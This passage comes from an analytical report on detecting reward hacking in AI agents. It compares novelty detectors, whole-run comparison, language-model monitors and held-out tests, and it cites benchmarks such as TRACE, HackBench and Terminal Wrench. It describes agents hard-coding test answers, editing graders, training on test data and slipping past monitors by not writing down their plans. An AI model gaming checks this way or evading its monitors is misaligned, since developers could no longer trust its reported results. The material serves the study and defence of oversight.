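The mix of novel and familiar cases limits what a novelty detector can catch. Let s be the share of hacks that involve novel states, c₁ the detector's catch rate on those hacks, and c₂ its catch rate on familiar ones. The fraction of all hacks it catches is then

s · c₁ + (1 − s) · c₂.

Suppose a developer runs an agent 1,000 times and 50 of the runs are hacks. The detector flags 90 per cent of the novel hacks, 5 per cent of the familiar ones and 5 per cent of the 950 honest runs. The last two rates are equal because the detector can't distinguish familiar hacks from honest work.

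If s is 0.4, the detector catches 18 of the 20 novel hacks and, on average, 1.5 of the 30 familiar ones. That is 39 per cent of all 50 hacks. It also raises 47.5 false alarms, so about 71 per cent of its alarms are false. If s is 0.1, it catches only 13.5 per cent of the hacks, and 88 per cent of its alarms are false.

A better detector of novel states wouldn't help much. Even if it caught every novel hack, the total would rise only to 43 per cent in the first case and 14.5 per cent in the second.

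The next table applies the same catch rates to some of the earlier shares. The row for Krakovna's list holds only if runs have the same mix as the list.

| Source of the share | Novel share | Hacks caught | False alarms among all alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krakovna's list | 39–65% | 38–60% | 61–71% |
| Thaman | 19–45% | 21–43% | 69–82% |
| Gabor and colleagues | 0–7% | 5–11% | 90–95% |

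Changing the alarm threshold to catch more hacks also produces more false alarms. When s is 0.4, a detector that flagged 20 per cent of honest runs and familiar hacks would catch 48 per cent of all hacks, but it would also flag 190 honest runs. If it flagged only 1 per cent of honest runs and familiar hacks and still caught 90 per cent of novel hacks, it would catch 37 per cent of all hacks, and about a third of its alarms would be false.

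### Comparing whole runs instead of single states

Instead of examining states one at a time, a detector could compare whole runs, or how often each state occurs, with past runs. The racing boat that circled a lagoon would then stand out, although every target it hit was an ordinary one. The formula would still apply, but c₂ could be much higher than 5 per cent.

This reply is correct, but comparing frequencies takes a lot of data. Suppose the customer-service agent leaves the rating link out of 5 per cent of friendly conversations and 10 per cent of hostile ones. A standard test would need about 435 conversations of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Even then, the test would show only that the agent is gaming the ratings, not which conversations it gamed.

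*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) set one of the first tests of this approach, using the traffic and pandemic simulators that Laidlaw and colleagues also used. The researchers trained policies of different sizes on faulty proxy rewards. One researcher then labelled each policy acceptable or problematic according to its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous cases. The detector had to identify the 38 problematic policies among the remaining 74 without seeing the true reward.

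The detector compared the suspect policy with a trusted one, a small or medium-sized network that people had checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. At regular points in a run of the suspect policy, it measured how differently the trusted policy would have acted in the same situation. It then summarised these differences by their average or their range (largest minus smallest).

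The table shows the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen problematic policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger are two measures of the distance between probability distributions.

| Task and fault in the proxy | Average Jensen–Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
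| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed rewarded instead of short commutes | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic, political cost ignored | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60 per cent on at least one task. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. A brief disagreement barely changes an average over 200 steps but can widen the range a lot, which may be why the range worked so much better there. Someone who doesn't know what the exploit will be can't know which summary to choose.

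These were small networks in two simulators, so the results are weak evidence about detectors for current agents. But Pan and colleagues also found a problem that isn't limited to small networks. With four of their nine faulty rewards, the true reward fell suddenly once the policy network passed a certain size, so extrapolating from smaller networks would have given little warning.

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025) report more encouraging results from a larger test in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*. They trained agents in 15 environments, including Atari games, simulated robots and three tasks they built to provoke hacking. Experts labelled 2,156 episodes and found hacking in 21.3 per cent. The researchers compared their combination of six detectors with three general-purpose anomaly detectors. In the table, precision is the share of alarms that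 were correct, and recall is the share of hacks caught.

| Detector | How it works | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination of six | Votes by specialised detectors | 78.4% | 81.7% |
| Autoencoder | Learns to reconstruct honest episodes and fails on unfamiliar ones | 72.4% | 67.1% |
| Isolation forest | Finds episodes that a few random splits separate from the rest | 70.1% | 64.5% |
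| One-class support vector machine | Draws a boundary round normal episodes | 68.7% | 62.3% |

Rearranging the formula gives a minimum share of unusual-looking hacks for each general-purpose detector. If the test episodes contained hacks at the overall rate, the autoencoder flagged about 7 per cent of honest episodes. Suppose it flagged familiar-looking hacks at the same rate and caught every unusual-looking one. Since it caught 67.1 per cent of all hacks, at least (0.671 − 0.069)/(1 − 0.069), or about 65 per cent, of them must have been unusual by its measure. The same calculation gives about 62 per cent for the isolation forest and 59 per cent for the support vector machine.

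Those percentages don't measure the share of hacks that involved novel states under the coding rule, because the detectors used patterns across whole episodes. If an agent repeats an ordinary loop for an entire game, an autoencoder trained on sequences of states, actions and rewards can flag the run as very unusual. In games and simulated robots, comparing whole runs can catch well over half of the hacks, so these results are some of the best support for the reply.

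The combination did better partly because it used information that a novelty detector lacks. One of its six parts compared the proxy reward with the true objective, and another tracked the correlation between them. Removing either one lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is low if either is low, from 0.80 to about 0.76. Removing any one of the other four lowered it only to 0.787 or above. In these experiments, a panel of experts had agreed on a measurable true objective for each environment. A developer who could measure the true objective in every episode could train on it instead of the proxy.

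Precision would also fall where hacks are rarer. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, the combination would catch about 41 of the 50 hacks in the opening example and raise about 58 false alarms, so nearly 60 per cent of its alarms would be false, compared with about 22 per cent in the study.

### Judges that read the record

Developers mostly monitor coding agents with language models that read a run and look for cheating. These monitors aren't pure novelty detectors, since their instructions usually describe cheating. But they have some of the same difficulties, because they also need a standard for normal work.

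TRACE, a collection by Deshpande and colleagues, tests this directly. It has 517 coding runs, 249 of them honest, and the hacks in the others cover 54 categories. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the runs, and software engineers checked them. The researchers gave monitors either one run at a time or a group of five or ten, in which a hack might stand out.

The best monitor, GPT-5.2, had a "detection rate" of 45 per cent when it judged runs one at a time and 63 per cent when it compared them. This rate is the average of two F1 scores, one for hacked runs and one for honest runs, not the percentage of hacks caught. A monitor that never raised a false alarm and caught only 12 per cent of the hacks would score about 45 per cent on these runs, while tossing a coin would score about 50 per cent.

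Claude Opus 4.5 came close to that hypothetical monitor. When it judged runs one at a time, it raised no false alarms but missed most of the hacks. When it could compare ten runs at once, its score rose by 34 points, the largest improvement of any model tested. This kind of comparison fits the ordinary meaning of "unusual", because the monitor only has to detect that one run differs from the others.

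The monitors also made mistakes unrelated to how unusual the hack was. They often treated the user's acceptance of the work in a transcript as evidence that nothing was wrong. They were also lenient when the coding agent admitted that its solution was inefficient.

*Terminal Wrench* reports a catch rate at a fixed level of false alarms, which fits the formula better. When GPT-5.4's threshold was set to flag 5 per cent of honest runs, it caught 82 per cent of the hacks if it could read the agent's reasoning. It caught 62 per cent after the researchers rewrote the reasoning to remove any mention of hacking, and 44 per cent when it saw only commands and outputs. In the opening example, it would catch 41 hacks with the original reasoning and 22 with no reasoning, with 47.5 false alarms in both cases. A monitor's success can therefore depend more on whether the agent writes down its plans than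 on what the agent does.

A smaller test had much worse results. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model 40 runs, some honest and some hacked, along with the task description and the recorded outcome. By majority vote over three attempts, the model missed 65 per cent of the hacks and flagged 62.5 per cent of the honest runs, which is worse than chance. With only 40 runs, the exact rates are uncertain. The hacks in *Terminal Wrench* may also have been easier to recognise, because the agents there had instructions to find ways past the checker.

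Long runs make detection harder still. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) built HackBench from 169 runs in which agents did machine-learning research. A monitor has to identify exactly which commands are part of a hack. The median run has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one such command. The median share of such commands in a run is 0.6 per cent.

The best of eight monitors, Claude Opus 5, had an average precision of 69.7 per cent and an average recall of 72.6 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol found almost as many of the hacking commands, with a recall of 68.6 per cent, but only 54.8 per cent of the commands it flagged were hacks. Every run in HackBench contains a hack, so these figures don't measure how often the monitors would flag a run without one.

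A simple calculation shows why a detector that judged commands separately would struggle. If it flagged 1 per cent of honest commands, independently of each other, the chance of at least one false alarm in 263 honest commands would be

1 − 0.99²⁶³ ≈ 0.93.

To keep false alarms to 5 per cent of runs, a novelty detector could flag only about one honest command in 5,000. At that threshold, a hack would have to look very unusual to be flagged.

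Most of the hacks in HackBench probably don't involve novel states. Li and colleagues point out that hacks in this kind of research look like normal progress when viewed one action at a time. One type adds the held-out test data to the training data with the commands any researcher would use to combine two files. Another, which counts as a novel state under the coding rule, edits the grader to report the best of several attempts instead of their average. In 128 of the 169 runs, the researchers had inserted the hack into an honest run, because natural hacks covered only a few types and were rare when the instructions prohibited them. The mix of novel and familiar hacks therefore depends largely on the researchers' choices.

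Monitors can also use a model's internal states. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) clusters these states and identifies the clusters associated with hacking. In 278 hacked responses, the model's states became more similar to those clusters, on average, before the first word that annotators had marked as part of a hack. The warning may come later than this suggests, because the text before that word can already discuss the exploit. Because the method measures similarity to known hacks rather than distance from normal behaviour, it could catch hacking in a familiar state that a novelty detector would miss, but it needs examples of hacking first.

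### When the reference set contains hacks

All these comparisons need a record of normal behaviour, and the easiest record to collect is the agent's own recent runs. If many of those runs are hacks, a detector trained on them will classify hacking as normal.

Many anomaly detectors flag a fixed fraction of cases, such as the most unusual 10 per cent. If 21.3 per cent of the runs are hacks, as in the episodes that experts labelled for Shihab and colleagues, a detector that flags 10 per cent of runs can catch at most 47 per cent of the hacks, even if it ranks every hack above every honest run. In practice it would do worse, because a hack that appears in a fifth of the runs isn't very unusual.

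The experiments on TRACE show a related effect. The researchers varied the proportion of honest runs in each group from 25 to 90 per cent. All the models got better at identifying the type of hack as the proportion of honest runs rose. In a group of ten with only two or three honest runs, the hacks are the normal behaviour and the honest runs are the outliers. (Deshpande and colleagues measured this effect on the descriptions of hacks that the monitors had already detected, so it doesn't directly show how many hacks they missed.)

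Detectors based on world models have a similar weakness. A world model predicts what an agent will observe after each action, and the detectors that Zollicoffer and colleagues built raise an alarm when the prediction is badly wrong. If the world model trains alongside the agent, it learns most about the states the agent visits most. An agent that has found a high-reward loop will repeat it constantly, and the model's predictions there will become very accurate. The exploit would then be among the behaviors least likely to raise an alarm.

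Updating the reference set doesn't solve the problem. Shihab and colleagues counted 67 per cent of the hacking as gradual, meaning it developed over 200 or more episodes. A detector that keeps retraining on recent episodes could come to treat a slowly growing hack as normal before ever flagging it. Without retraining, though, the detector will eventually flag legitimate behaviour too, because a learning agent's behaviour also changes as it improves.

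The obvious remedy is a reference set that people have checked. The autoencoder in the experiment above learned only from episodes that experts had judged free of hacking, and the traffic and pandemic tests supplied a trusted policy. Both approaches need somebody who can recognise hacking, which is easier in a game of Pong than in a million characters of machine-learning research. The labels will be least reliable for the familiar hacks that look most like honest work.

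Discarding flagged runs can also change the mix of remaining hacks. In the opening example with s at 0.4, the detector misses 2 novel hacks and 28.5 familiar ones, so only about 7 per cent of the missed hacks are novel. If the developer trains the agent on the unflagged runs and the next batch of hacks has the same mix as the missed ones, the same detector would catch only about 11 per cent of that batch. Pan and colleagues warn more generally that a policy trained against an anomaly detector will be under pressure to get past it. Familiar hacks are an easy way to do that.

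### Good solutions that look strange

Apart from random error, a novelty detector can raise false alarms when an agent finds a legitimately better solution. Developers train agents to find such solutions, which often differ from everything in the reference set.

The problem arises even in a simple world. Zollicoffer and colleagues trained an agent to walk from the left side of a small grid, through a door, to a goal on the right. Looking back at the door didn't help the agent reach the goal, so the world model's training data rarely included views of the door from the right. When the researchers disabled the goal, the agent looked back, and the detector flagged this harmless view of the door instead of the disabled goal. The detector's accuracy was 0.49. It rose to 0.91 after they trained the agent from both sides of the grid, because the detector no longer flagged the back of the door as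 novel.

False alarm rates also differ greatly between detectors. In unchanged environments, the researchers' main method raised false alarms no more than 1 per cent of the time. An older method averaged 27.5 per cent on simulated robots and 30.8 per cent on Atari games. A detector with a 30 per cent rate would raise 285 false alarms on the 950 honest runs in the opening example.

Those tests contained no inventive solutions, which would increase the share of false alarms. Suppose 10 per cent of honest runs contain a clever new approach, and the detector flags 90 per cent of these, the same rate as for novel hacks. It still flags 5 per cent of the other honest runs. When s is 0.4, the detector then raises about 128 false alarms and 19.5 real ones, so 87 per cent of its alarms are false, up from 71 per cent.

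A person has to examine each alarm, and telling a hack from a good idea can take an expert. Li and colleagues describe a case from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a target as quickly as possible. METR observed agents freezing parts of the model or stopping training the moment it reached the target, and METR needed the contest's human maintainer to separate these brittle gains from legitimate improvements.

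How much harm a false alarm does also depends on what it triggers. If an alarm only sends a run to a reviewer, a developer might accept several false ones for each hack. If it stops the agent or lowers its reward, the same error rate could suppress many of the best solutions. Shihab and colleagues estimate that a stricter threshold would raise their combination's precision to 85–90 per cent but lower its recall to 65–70 per cent.

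Penalizing unfamiliar answers improved results in the experiments on learned reward models, but the goal there was mostly to keep a chatbot's answers sensible. An agent asked to make a program four times faster has more need to do something nobody has done before.

### Checks that don't depend on novelty

Many hacks are easier to catch by checking the result or to prevent by removing the opportunity. Neither approach requires a reference set of normal behaviour.

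Held-out tests expose hard-coded answers whether or not hard-coding is unusual, as they did with the SpecBench compiler that looked up stored outputs. But Gabor and colleagues found that held-out tests added very little to a language-model judge, which was already highly effective in clear cases. Held-out tests also can't distinguish hacking from ordinary bugs, because both can cause a program to fail.

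A hidden test can't catch a correct answer that the agent copied. The published bug fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 Max retrieved on SWE-bench Pro, for example, would pass any reasonable hidden test. To prevent this kind of copying, the developer has to restrict access to the answers, as Cursor did. Restricting access was also one of the repairs that together removed most of the exploits in Thaman's benchmark.

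Restrictions also have gaps. NIST points out that an agent able to write and run code has many ways to interact with its environment, and so many unintended routes to a solution. A developer can block only the routes somebody has thought of. A novelty detector is most useful for the others, because an agent that finds an unforeseen way out of its workspace will often enter a novel state.

The next table shows how the methods might divide the work. The entries are judgements about typical cases.

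| Exploit | Novelty detector, state by state | Held-out tests | Restricted access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard-coding the visible tests' answers | Misses it | Catch it | Helps if the agent can work without seeing the answers |
| Copying a correct published fix | Misses it | Miss it | Prevents it |
| Training on the grader's test data | Misses it | Catch it if the held-out data are separate | Prevents it |
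| Replacing the grading function | Catches it | Catch it if they run elsewhere | Prevents it |
| Adding unnecessary but genuine tasks to raise a score | Misses it | Miss it | Helps if the agent can't edit the task list |

Records from outside the agent's workspace can settle cases that its transcript leaves open. *BenchShield* distinguishes several kinds of evidence. The transcript shows what the agent tried, and the grader's source code shows which attempts could have affected the score. A record of the outcome shows whether an attempt did affect it, and the environment's configuration shows whether the opportunity existed. If an agent edits a test file but the grader restores the original before scoring, the edit may not have affected the score, and only the last three kinds of evidence would reveal that.

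Combining methods helps most when they catch different hacks. Suppose the developer in the opening example adds held-out tests that catch 60 per cent of familiar hacks, independently of the novelty detector, and no novel ones. The chance of catching a familiar hack rises from 5 per cent to

1 − 0.95 × 0.4 = 62 per cent.

With s at 0.4, the two methods together catch about 73 per cent of all hacks, compared with 39 per cent for the novelty detector alone. With s at 0.1, they catch about 65 per cent, compared with 13.5 per cent for the detector alone. The held-out tests would also flag some failures that aren't hacks, but a developer usually wants to know about those too.
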